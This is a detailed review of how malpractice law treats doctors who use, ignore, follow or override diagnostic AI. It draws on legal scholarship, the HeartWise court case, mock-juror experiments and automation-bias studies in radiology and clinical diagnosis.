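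The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of American law called restatements. It approved one on medical malpractice on 21 May 2024, according to Practical Neurology's *Updated Medical Malpractice Legal Standards Detailed in New Report* (2025). The new standard is "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances, as quoted in epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025). UNLV's *Chapter 4.B.1* explains that custom now informs the standard but does not determine it.

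The difference is subtle because the new standard still depends on doctors' opinions, but it is based on what they regard as competent, whereas the older rule is based on what they usually do. Suppose most radiologists work without a bleed detector because their hospitals won't pay for one, but agree that a competent department would have it. The hospitals and radiologists would have a good defence under the older rule and a weaker one under the new standard. Conversely, if doctors widely use a tool they distrust, their use is evidence of custom, but poor evidence that they think competent care requires it.

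Peters, who advised the restatement's drafters, strongly supports the change. Courts deferred to medical custom partly because they trusted doctors to put patients before profit, and he thinks this trust is out of date. For example, doctors who own an X-ray facility order X-rays far more often than other doctors. CAD also spread after Medicare raised its payment for it, which supports his view. He also notes that the older rule discourages good innovations, because a doctor who tries something new departs from custom by definition.

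It is unclear how much will change in practice. Peters says that nearly half the states had already abandoned the custom-based standard in law and that many others ignored it in court, where experts often testify about "acceptable" care without mentioning what most doctors do. Satz and Vertinsky, however, found that custom was still critical in most states. They may disagree partly because they classify states differently, since a state can tell juries to ask what a reasonable doctor would do while its courts still treat ordinary practice as the best evidence of that. The restatement also doesn't bind any court, and epocrates notes that states may adopt it to different degrees and at different times.

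In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and colleagues (2025) write that the restatement endorses evidence-based guidelines but leaves open how courts should treat differences in their quality. This could matter a lot for AI, because a patient's lawyer might present a guideline's conditional recommendation, based on very uncertain evidence, as proof of what competent doctors do. The restatement apparently has no rule for how much a court should discount such a recommendation.

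### Why ignoring AI has been the safer choice

In the same year as Froomkin and his colleagues, three other legal scholars reached a much more conservative view of the law as it then stood. Price, Gerke and Cohen, writing in the medical journal *JAMA*, set out eight scenarios in which an AI system gives good or bad advice and a doctor follows or rejects it. In a later version of the exercise, the patient has migraines. There is a usual drug, and a newer one that doctors are discouraged from using for migraine because of its potentially severe side effects. Four of the eight scenarios end well and so give the patient nothing to sue over. The other four end in injury:

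| AI recommends | Doctor prescribes | Right drug for this patient | Is the doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual drug | Usual drug | Newer drug | Probably not |
| Usual drug | Newer drug | Usual drug | Probably |
| Newer drug | Usual drug | Newer drug | Probably not |
| Newer drug | Newer drug | Usual drug | Probably |

Whatever the AI recommends, a doctor is probably safe from liability if she prescribes the usual drug but takes a legal risk if she prescribes the newer one. She therefore has an incentive to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway, and her patients lose the benefit of any advice that is better than usual practice.

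Price and his co-authors expected the last row to change first. If following AI became an accepted practice, a doctor who followed bad advice could defend herself by showing that colleagues would have done the same. They thought the third row would change more slowly, because many American courts protect a doctor who follows the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession, even when that practice is outdated. On this view, doctors would be allowed to follow AI well before they were required to.

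Froomkin and colleagues think this protection is narrower. It covers real disagreement among experts about which treatment is better, they argue, but would not help doctors who simply refuse to modernise when a new technique is demonstrably superior. The two groups therefore differ less over legal doctrine than over how soon the evidence for AI will be beyond reasonable dispute. In breast screening, a doctor who rejects MASAI's approach appears to have the support of at least a respectable minority, since the European guideline panel suggests not replacing double reading with one radiologist and AI.

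The migraine example works less well for diagnosis. A doctor who is unsure about a drug can prescribe the usual one, but the radiologist in the stroke case has no usual answer because she has to say whether this particular scan shows a bleed. She can follow custom in deciding how carefully to look, and perhaps whether to ask a colleague, but not in deciding what the scan shows. If she wrongly reports no bleed, a jury would probably want to know why she dismissed the flag.

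### Would hospitals then do without the doctors?

The third step in Froomkin and colleagues' argument is mostly economic. They expect AI to be expensive to build but cheap to run, and compare it with MRI. An early MRI scanner cost about $2 million, plus $1 million to install, but many patients share each machine, so the cost per patient is low and failing to use one can now be malpractice. They argue that AI should spread even more easily because a hospital can send its images to a computer anywhere.

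Adoption has been harder than this suggests. Berz reports that the NHS lists 29 compliance steps for adopting AI and considers 20 of them legally necessary. The slow uptake of retinal screening in American clinics, which need cameras and trained staff, suggests that the software can be a small part of the cost. High costs would delay a legal duty because courts are less likely to require an expensive precaution.

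At first, hospitals that adopt AI would pay for both the AI and their doctors. Froomkin and colleagues expect them to recover the money by giving each doctor more AI results to check. As the load grows, doctors would check less carefully but remain just as liable for what they miss. Eventually the doctors would rebel, their insurance premiums would offset some of the savings, or the hospital would remove them from the process.

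Some of this is visible in breast screening, where AI has cut radiologists' reading workload. But in the Danish programme a radiologist still makes every final decision. Students have also kept choosing radiology, although Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Froomkin and colleagues themselves cite a report that the share of American applicants choosing diagnostic radiology in 2017–18 was the highest since 2010.

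Malpractice law may also contribute little to the loss of doctors. No court told the Danish and Swedish programmes to adopt AI, and saving radiologists' time was an obvious attraction. Froomkin and colleagues concede that economic pressure alone could produce a similar result. If so, changing malpractice law might slow the loss of doctors but would not prevent it.

### What happens to the training data?

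The fourth step is that many diagnostic systems learn from images that expert doctors have labelled, for example as "tumour" or "no tumour". If a manufacturer invented a scanner with sharper images, an experienced radiologist could probably read them with little difficulty, but Froomkin and colleagues argue that an AI system would need a new set of labelled examples. If hospitals had stopped employing radiologists years earlier, there might be too few experts left to label them.

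One solution is for the old system to label images for the new one, but this requires scanning the same patients with both machines. That is harmless for skin photographs, but with CT it would expose many people to extra radiation. Another solution is to replace experts' opinions with what eventually happened to each patient, as MASAI did in counting cancers that appeared after screening. This gives better labels, but it takes years, and an AI system could be making the same mistake all that time.

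The problem gets worse if AI also chooses the treatment. If it always recommends a drug for a certain cancer, there will be no new data on how similar patients would have done with radiotherapy, so an error could go undetected. Medicine already has a version of this problem. Peters gives the example of radical mastectomy, an extensive operation for breast cancer. Surgeons' confidence in it delayed clinical trials of the operation for decades. But doctors treat similar patients differently, and this variation sometimes reveals a better treatment. A single AI system in every hospital could remove much of that variation.

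The labelling problem depends on the technology of 2019, and newer systems may need far fewer expert labels. The treatment problem is more durable, because even a better algorithm would have no data on the results of a treatment that nobody receives. Randomised trials could supply that data if hospitals kept enough independent experts to suspect a problem and run the trials.

Price and his co-authors doubt that any of this will happen soon, because the respectable-minority rule lets doctors continue to practise without AI. Although the rule can protect a radiologist from a lawsuit, a hospital could still cut her job.

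### Approval, endorsement and transparency

Berz, writing mainly about English law, accepts that a duty to use AI could arise but says greater accuracy alone would not create one. She would require that regulators have approved the tool, that an authoritative body such as NICE has endorsed it, and that doctors can find out in advance what it is for, what data it was trained on and where it performs badly.

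If a tool meets all three conditions, a doctor who doesn't use it would have to explain why. She might say that the tool was unavailable, that her patient was unlike those it was designed for, or that the patient had refused it. She could also cite evidence that its training data were biased, but general unease would not be enough.

Berz adds that doctors would have a duty to follow the tool only if they could understand, in clinical terms, why it produced this result for this patient. A score such as "malignancy risk: 0.72" would not be enough on its own. She suggests also showing which of the patient's features drove the estimate, how uncertain it is, and whether the patient falls outside the range of the training data. (Whether such explanations help doctors spot errors is a separate and difficult question.) Even if this condition were met, doctors would only have to take the advice seriously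 and justify departing from it.

Following AI can also be negligent. Berz describes a hypothetical case in which a tool fails to flag a brain tumour, the doctor orders no further tests, and the delay does irreversible harm. NICE's endorsement of the tool would give the doctor a good starting defence, but she could lose it if she had used the tool for a case it was not designed for, or if the patient's symptoms pointed to a tumour anyway. Froomkin and colleagues agree that a doctor should not follow an obviously absurd diagnosis, but they warn that overriding a machine with a much better record would be a "terrible malpractice risk". A doctor could therefore have reason to fear a lawsuit whether she follows the AI or overrides it.

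England's stroke software is a useful test of these conditions, because nearly every stroke unit uses it even though NICE has not recommended it for routine use. On Berz's account, a radiologist should therefore have no duty to follow it yet. But she also accepts that professional custom may replace formal endorsement once doctors generally consider a tool reliable. The ordinary *Bolam* and *Bolitho* tests would then apply, and they do not require a tool to be transparent. The condition that protects doctors most could therefore disappear as a tool becomes popular.

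Doctors prescribe medicines without knowing exactly how they work, and can be negligent for not prescribing them, so one might ask why AI should have to be explainable. Berz answers that a drug has met clear standards of safety and effectiveness, and that approval of an AI system does not yet offer the same assurance. This is a good reason for caution now, but it implies that rigorous enough testing could replace some of the need for explanation. Her third condition therefore looks more like a response to weak regulation than a permanent principle.

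### Weighing the costs and benefits

Judge Hand offered a simple way to think about precautions in another case about boats, *Carroll Towing* (1947). Let B be the burden of taking a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

If a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the size of the reduction. Courts rarely put real numbers into the formula, and Berz notes that it is not part of English law. It still helps to show what a court would need to know.

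Suppose that radiologists miss a serious condition in 0.5% of the patients they scan, that an AI tool cuts this to 0.3%, and that each miss causes $1 million of harm. The expected saving per patient is

(0.005 − 0.003) × $1,000,000 = $2,000.

If the tool costs $50 per patient, including any extra false alarms, not using it looks careless. This is essentially the second step of the argument that courts will require AI.

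Now suppose that for one group of patients, perhaps people with a rare condition, the tool raises the miss rate from 0.5% to 0.6%. For each of them, using it adds

(0.006 − 0.005) × $1,000,000 = $1,000

of expected harm. The average for all patients can still be 0.3%. If this group makes up a tenth of patients, the tool need only have a miss rate of about 0.27% among everyone else. A rule based on the average would then require doctors to use a tool that makes care worse for one patient in ten.

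A doctor who knew this could use the tool for most patients and not use it for the rest. Usually she won't know, because a trial can be large enough to establish the average benefit but include too few people from the group to show whether the tool helps or harms them. Suppose a trial included 500 of them. The researchers would expect 1.5 misses at a miss rate of 0.3% and three at 0.6%, so if they saw two, they could not tell whether the tool had helped or harmed these patients.

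Berz concludes that when the inputs are unknowable, "the economic model stalls". Is that right? One could reply that a doctor can act on a best guess. Let q be the chance that her patient is someone for whom the tool does harm. If it saves $2,000 for other patients and costs $1,000 for these, the expected benefit, ignoring the price of the tool, is

$2,000 × (1 − q) − $1,000 × q = $2,000 − $3,000q,

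which is positive as long as q is below two-thirds. On these numbers, a doctor with no special reason for doubt should use the tool.

But the $1,000 is also a guess. If the tool's miss rate in the group were 2%, using it would add $15,000 of expected harm per patient in the group, and the doctor should stop using it once q exceeded about 12%. So she needs to know both how likely her patient is to belong to such a group and how badly the tool performs there. When a patient differs from the training data in some obvious way, she may have good reason to worry but no figure for either. She then can't complete the calculation, and a court would struggle to call either choice unreasonable.

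Berz also thinks it is morally wrong to improve care for most patients by accepting worse care for minorities and people with rare conditions, even if the total benefit is positive. The formula leaves out this concern because a dollar of harm counts the same no matter who suffers it.

### The HeartWise case

In May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia), a case about a death that followed computerised heart screening. The case is less about AI than it might sound, but it shows how a court can divide responsibility between doctors and a software company.

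Joshua Sampson, 29, wanted to know whether he had inherited the congenital heart defect that killed his father. He went to a clinic that offered a set of up to 31 tests under licence from HeartWise, a Texas company. The clinic sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose staff entered them into software that classified each result as normal or abnormal. The ultrasound measurements of his heart came back as normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images themselves before Sampson died. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. Seventeen days later he collapsed and died, and an autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

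His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial court ruled against her on everything without a trial, and the Supreme Court reversed part of that decision:

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Failed | Interpreting tests and diagnosing patients was the doctors' job |
| Negligence by the doctors and clinic | Revived | They had never asked the trial court to dismiss it |
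| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | A jury could find that Sampson had relied on its website |
| Fraud by the clinic | Failed | No evidence that its waiting-room advertising changed what he did |

The court did not decide whether doctors must use such software or follow it. It also did not find that these doctors were careless; it revived that claim on procedural grounds. The software applied screening protocols developed by a doctor at the University of Minnesota, and nothing in the judgment suggests that the software learned from data as modern AI does.

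The negligence claim against HeartWise is the most relevant part of the case. HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray, whose results doctors interpret, and its contract left final decisions about patients to the clinic. Both points helped it avoid liability for the missed diagnosis. But the court said HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of its protocols. Sampson's widow had not alleged a mistake in either and had no evidence of one. A patient who could prove that an algorithm was faulty would have a stronger claim than hers, although the court also rejected hers for other reasons.

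Her own cardiology expert blamed the clinic, testifying that the programme was built for people in their fifties and that a 29-year-old with Sampson's history should never have gone through it. If a jury agreed, the doctors' mistake would have been using the software on the wrong patient, and a "normal" result would not have excused them.

### Proving that AI would have helped

A patient who sues because her doctor did not use AI must also prove that the tool would probably have prevented her injury. A good average record doesn't prove that it would have caught her tumour. Her lawyers could run the stored scan through the software, but the manufacturer may have updated it since her treatment. Froomkin and colleagues note that, strictly, she would need a snapshot of the data the system could have relied on at the time.

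When a doctor has used AI, the hospital or the manufacturer may hold the records that the patient needs. Berz argues that English courts could count missing records against whoever had a duty to keep them. In *Keefe* (2010), the court looked more favourably on a worker's evidence because the employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise assessments. Courts might treat a hospital similarly if it deleted an AI system's outputs or never recorded why its doctors overrode them. But in *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012), the judge refused to draw an adverse inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to preserve it.

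## Does the risk of being sued push doctors to agree with AI?

When a doctor overrides an AI system's correct diagnosis, the patient's lawyer can point out that the doctor was given the right answer and rejected it. If juries punish that mistake more harshly than following bad advice, a cautious doctor has a reason to follow the AI even when she trusts her own judgement more. The advice would then bind her in practice, even though no court or guideline required it.

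Suppose a doctor thinks there is a chance p that the AI is wrong about her patient, and that either kind of mistake would do the same harm. If she follows the AI and it is wrong, she will lose the lawsuit with probability F. If she overrides it and it was right, she will lose with probability R. Overriding is legally safer only if

(1 − p) × R < p × F, or equivalently p > R ÷ (R + F).

If R and F are equal, she should override the AI whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If R is three times F, she should override it only when she is more than 75% sure it is wrong. When she is between 50% and 75% sure, she protects herself by following advice she believes is probably wrong.

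The argument depends on R being larger than F. Several teams have tested this by asking members of the public to imagine they are jurors.

### When the AI catches what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this with the stroke case in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 US adults, according to *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025). About half read about the missed brain bleed. The others read about a radiologist who missed a lung cancer, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

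The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether there was an AI system, whether it had found the problem, and whether jurors learned its error rate. Each juror then answered one question, which was whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

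| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; false omission rate of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; false discovery rate of 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In both cases, jurors were significantly harsher on a radiologist who had contradicted a correct AI system than on one who had worked without AI. They were slightly more lenient when the AI had also missed the problem, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

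Hindsight was a problem for radiologists long before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone points out an abnormality on an image, jurors struggle to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. The patient's expert usually points it out after the harm, but in the stroke case the software had done so before the patient received the t-PA.

Bernstein suggests another explanation in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, which is that people tend to think of AI as magic. This fits the stroke case, where the penalty for contradicting the system disappeared when jurors learned that half of its positive results were wrong. In the cancer case, the penalty shrank only a little. Real tools can have false discovery rates much higher than 50%, as CAD did, so a defence lawyer with the real figures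 might do better than the experiment suggests.

The effect of the false omission rate is harder to explain. The researchers think that mentioning any error rate reminds jurors that mistakes happen. But an error rate of 1% makes the AI sound excellent, and jurors may have concluded that a bleed it missed must have been very hard to see. That reasoning would be weak, because if only 1% of patients had a bleed, a system that never flagged anything would also have a false omission rate of 1%.

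The experiment doesn't measure F, because both groups of jurors judged a missed bleed and neither judged a radiologist who had agreed with a false flag. That radiologist reports a bleed that isn't there, and her patient may go without a drug that could have dissolved the clot. The experiment therefore doesn't support using 72.9% for R and 50.0% for F, which would mean that a radiologist should override only when she is at least 59% sure that the AI is wrong.

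The figures suggest that the legal pressure depends on what the AI reports. Missing a bleed carried a much higher legal risk for the radiologist if the AI had flagged it. An all-clear from the AI changed her risk very little, unless jurors were also told that the AI's error rate was low. Fear of lawsuits may therefore push radiologists to accept the AI's flags more than its all-clears.

### Reading the scan twice

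The same group published a second experiment in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 jurors read a version of the stroke case in which the radiologist contradicted a correct AI flag. Half were told that she had read the scan once, after seeing the flag. The other half were told that she had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result and had reached the same conclusion each time.

When the radiologist read the scan once, 74.7% of jurors found that she had not met her duty of care, compared with 52.9% when she read it twice. AJMC notes that the second figure is close to the earlier result for a radiologist who worked without AI, so reading the scan twice may have removed most of the penalty for contradicting the AI's flag.

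It isn't clear which part of the procedure the jurors liked. The abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* acknowledges that the unaided first reading alone could explain the result, since no juror read about a radiologist who looked twice after the flag. Perhaps the first reading convinced jurors that the radiologist had formed her own opinion and had not simply dismissed the software. The rules for CAD also called for an unaided first reading, for clinical reasons.

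Bernstein describes the choice as a trade-off in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), because a second reading takes time and each practice has to decide what the legal protection is worth. Many hospitals buy AI partly to save radiologists' time, and a second reading would use up some of the time saved. The experiment shows only that a second reading makes the radiologist look more careful, not that it benefits patients, because in both versions she missed the bleed and the patient suffered the same brain damage.

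### Rejecting good advice and following bad advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a different set of experiments, which come closer to comparing R with F. The researchers asked a representative sample of 2,000 American adults about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system that the hospital routinely uses recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation. Either way, the treatment harms the patient, so the advice turns out to be bad if the doctor accepted it and good if the doctor rejected it.

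The jurors rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, later repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. German courts usually appoint independent medical experts and often rely heavily on their opinions, so there the doctors' views are a better guide than the public's. Higher ratings are better for the doctor:

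| Dose the AI advised | Dose the doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard | High | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

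The largest gap in 2020, between 5.77 and 3.87, overstates the effect of agreeing with the AI, because the doctor with the lowest rating had both rejected the AI's advice and given an unusually high dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is fairer. Agreeing with the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points among doctors who gave the standard dose (5.77 against 4.55), and by the same amount among those who gave the high dose. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points among doctors who responded to the AI in the same way. For these jurors, agreeing with the AI therefore protected a doctor more than following ordinary practice did.

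When the AI advised the high dose, jurors in 2020 thought slightly better of the doctor who gave it than of the one who refused. This fits poorly with the eight scenarios that Price and his co-authors set out, in which a doctor who sticks to usual care is probably safe from liability whatever the AI recommends. Tobia and colleagues regard the difference in jurors' opinions as small, and conclude that malpractice law may be less of an obstacle to unusual AI advice than legal scholars had feared.

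The advantage of agreeing was about two-thirds smaller among the Americans surveyed in 2023, at 0.42 points. Tacconelli and colleagues present their results as a successful replication, and the four ratings did come out in the same order, but the size of the drop deserves more attention. The public may have become less impressed by AI, or the two studies may have recruited different kinds of people, since they used different survey companies. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as its use became more common. The newer figures don't support that prediction, although they predate much of the recent growth in doctors' use of AI.

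German doctors were more forgiving than the public in every version. Even the doctor who rejected the AI's standard advice and gave the high dose got 5.31 out of 7. The German doctors also rated following the AI's unusual advice as highly as following its standard advice. A German doctor facing a court-appointed expert may therefore have less to fear whichever way she decides, but she still has some reason to agree with the AI.

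A doctor can attract a lot of blame without having a reason to agree with AI. A commentary in *JAMA Health Forum* by Christopher Myers and two co-authors, described in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), cites research in which people consistently held physicians more liable for bad outcomes involving AI than they held hospitals, AI vendors or regulators. The commentary warns that doctors face an "almost superhuman" burden, because they can err by relying on bad advice or by ignoring good advice. If people blamed doctors equally for both mistakes, R and F would both be high and doctors would be under great stress, but the law would give them no reason to prefer one mistake to the other. The juror experiments suggest that the blame is unequal.

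### From mock jurors to real lawsuits

All these jurors read a short description and answered alone. Real jurors would hear expert witnesses on both sides and then argue with one another. An expert for the radiologist would presumably explain how often such systems raise false alarms, so a real trial may be closer to the versions in which jurors learned the error rates. The patient's expert could reply that this flag was correct and the bleed was visible.

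The experiments also begin after the patient has been harmed. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on both the chance of harm and the chance that a jury will blame her for it. A radiologist who overrides flags only when she is nearly certain will rarely be sued. But nobody sues over the false flags she correctly rejected, so a jury may never hear about them.

Most malpractice claims settle, but jurors' opinions still matter because lawyers bargain with a likely verdict in mind. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the *Nature Health* study, told Penn State that such findings could help a hospital decide whether to settle. Findings from mock jurors could therefore affect real payments even if they are a poor guide to what real juries would decide.

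Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. A judge would decide any that reached trial. Berlin found in earlier data from Cook County, Illinois, that the time between the introduction of a new imaging technology and the first lawsuit over it fell from more than ten years for ultrasound to four for MRI.

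### Do doctors act on this fear?

There is little direct evidence. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on doctors' attitudes to AI, found only three studies that explored malpractice and four that explored liability. Most physicians in the research it covers said they would rely on their own or a colleague's judgement if the AI disagreed with them.

Interviews suggest that legal worries can push doctors in either direction. For *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) showed ten physicians a mock-up of a system that recommends drug doses. One worried about how a lawyer might use a record that she had rejected its advice. Yet most said they would disregard the AI if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to extra liability. The juror experiments would encourage the opposite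 behaviour. Doctors may not know how jurors think, and Mansi and Riedl cite earlier research showing that physicians often misjudge their legal risk. But ten interviews about a mock-up can't establish what doctors do in practice.

Doctors seem to worry more when the AI has raised an alarm. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a family doctor imagined a tool that flags a patient as a suicide risk. The doctor talks to the patient and judges that there is no immediate danger, but the patient later dies. Would the flag make the doctor liable? Unlike a dosing recommendation, which is one opinion among several, a flag about suicide or a brain bleed is a specific warning that somebody ignored.

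The closest thing to a behavioural test is a small experiment in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023). Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. In the first session they had no AI. In the others they saw results they believed came from AI, but the researchers had chosen the results and deliberately made 12 of them wrong. In one of these sessions the radiologists believed the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another they believed the researchers would delete them.

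The fake AI flagged eight patients without cancer as abnormal. Without AI, the radiologists recommended a CT for 51.4% of them. With AI, this rose to 80.5% when the radiologists thought its results would be deleted and 86.0% when they thought the results would stay on file. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing feels legally safer when the AI's opinion is on record.

If so, the record explains only about a sixth of the total increase. The radiologists mostly went along with the false flags even when they expected no record of the flags to be kept. The 5.5-point difference is also only about two decisions out of 40. The radiologists may have been avoiding embarrassment rather than lawsuits, but they knew that nobody could sue them over an experiment, so a permanent record might matter more in a real hospital. Keeping the record made no statistically significant difference for the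 four cancers that the fake AI cleared.

More liability may not always lead doctors to agree with AI more. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) analyses a theoretical market in which doctors earn money by using AI and the manufacturer decides whether to make it equally accurate for different groups of patients. When liability is low, doctors overuse the tool for the group it serves less well, because the payment outweighs the legal risk. At moderate levels, fear of being sued leads them to use it too little. At high levels, the manufacturer makes the tool equally accurate, which lowers the legal risk, and doctors overuse it again for the payment. The model uses no data on real doctors and concerns whether they use AI, not whether they agree with it. But it shows that the effect of tougher liability can depend on how manufacturers respond and who pays for the tool.

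### Extra tests after a flag

A doctor who disagrees with an AI flag can order another test instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Doctors call this defensive medicine when the purpose is to protect themselves and the patient is unlikely to benefit. Baird explained the incentive to Penn State: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." The follow-up tests cause the patient anxiety and discomfort, and everyone shares the cost.

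Defensive medicine is common without AI. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices* cites an estimate that about three-quarters of physicians worldwide practise it in some form. In the paper's own survey of Turkish emergency doctors, extra imaging was one of the most frequent examples. A written AI warning is unlikely to make such doctors order fewer scans.

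*Defensive healthcare practice*, a review of interview studies, found that doctors who ordered tests of little value were usually more afraid of missing something serious than of a claim or complaint. The clearest exception was electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labour, which staff linked directly to litigation. Their fear had some basis, because courts kept relying on the technology after the evidence for it had weakened.

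Nobody appears to have measured how much defensive testing AI causes. Sánchez calls the prediction that doctors will order more tests to resolve ambiguous AI output "plausible but untested". False alarms and biopsies both rose at the clinics that introduced CAD, which may be a sign of defensive testing. But the radiologists there may have believed CAD's marks were correct, and the figures can't show whether they acted on that belief or on fear of being sued.

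AI did not increase false alarms in the MASAI trial, which is reassuring about the software but less so about American radiologists, who work under the threat of a jury trial. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals keep the AI's flags permanently on a patient's images. A better test would compare these hospitals with others that use the same software but delete the flags. If radiologists order more follow-up scans where the flags are kept, but find no more disease, a likely reason would be fear that the flags could be used against them in court.

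## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

A doctor who goes along with the AI to avoid a lawsuit does no harm when the AI is right. What matters for patients is whether she can tell its good advice from its bad advice, and two rates measure this. The catch rate is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the doctor still reaches the right answer. The keep rate is the share of cases with right advice in which she also reaches the right answer. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, and her keep and catch rates are k and c, her overall accuracy is

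a × k + (1 − a) × c.

Studies often report only this total, which can hide very different behaviour. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases:

| Doctor | Keep rate | Catch rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Somewhat sceptical | 95% | 45% | 90% |
| Very sceptical | 91% | 81% | 90% |

All three doctors are right exactly as often as the AI alone. The very sceptical doctor corrects four in five of the AI's mistakes but also rejects about one in eleven of its right answers, which cancels out the benefit.

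Doctors also make mistakes without AI, so a low catch rate does not prove that the AI misled them. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, though some trainees might have given the same answer anyway. Researchers can see who changed a right answer to a wrong one if they record the doctor's opinion before she sees the AI's, as in the seven clinical studies that *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) analyses. But this may also make doctors look more independent than they would be in a clinic where they see the AI's answer first.

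### Radiologists who received wrong advice

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

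| Radiologists' experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists caught fewer than half of the errors. Someone who copied the AI's suggestions for those 40 mammograms would have been right 70% of the time. The rates in the table imply that the very experienced radiologists were right about 71% of the time and the inexperienced ones about 62%, so the inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying every suggestion.

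These figures probably exaggerate the danger in a real clinic. Choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be a matter of judgement, and a clinician can choose the wrong one without missing a cancer. Sánchez also cautions that the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how they use a real product.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment with a better baseline, because its nine readers looked at the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers gave these scans the lowest suspicion rating 19 times out of 30 without AI, but only 7 times with the false mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Thirty ratings per group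 are too few to show that experts are unaffected by false marks, but the results are consistent with the finding by Dratsch's team that experience helps.

### Doctors who consulted a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

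Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the answers. The average score was 84.9% in the group offered unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group offered some flawed advice. The first group put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second in 76.1%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with unaltered advice, it was right in about 62% of the flawed ones. That is much better than Dratsch's radiologists did, but it overstates how often doctors caught the errors, because NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT and the rest did not see its advice.

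The trial shows that even doctors who have learned to be wary of bad advice do worse with it than with good advice. It doesn't show whether doctors given flawed advice would have done better alone, because every doctor had access to some version of ChatGPT. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to significantly below its starting level, while right advice made a correct decision ten times as likely.

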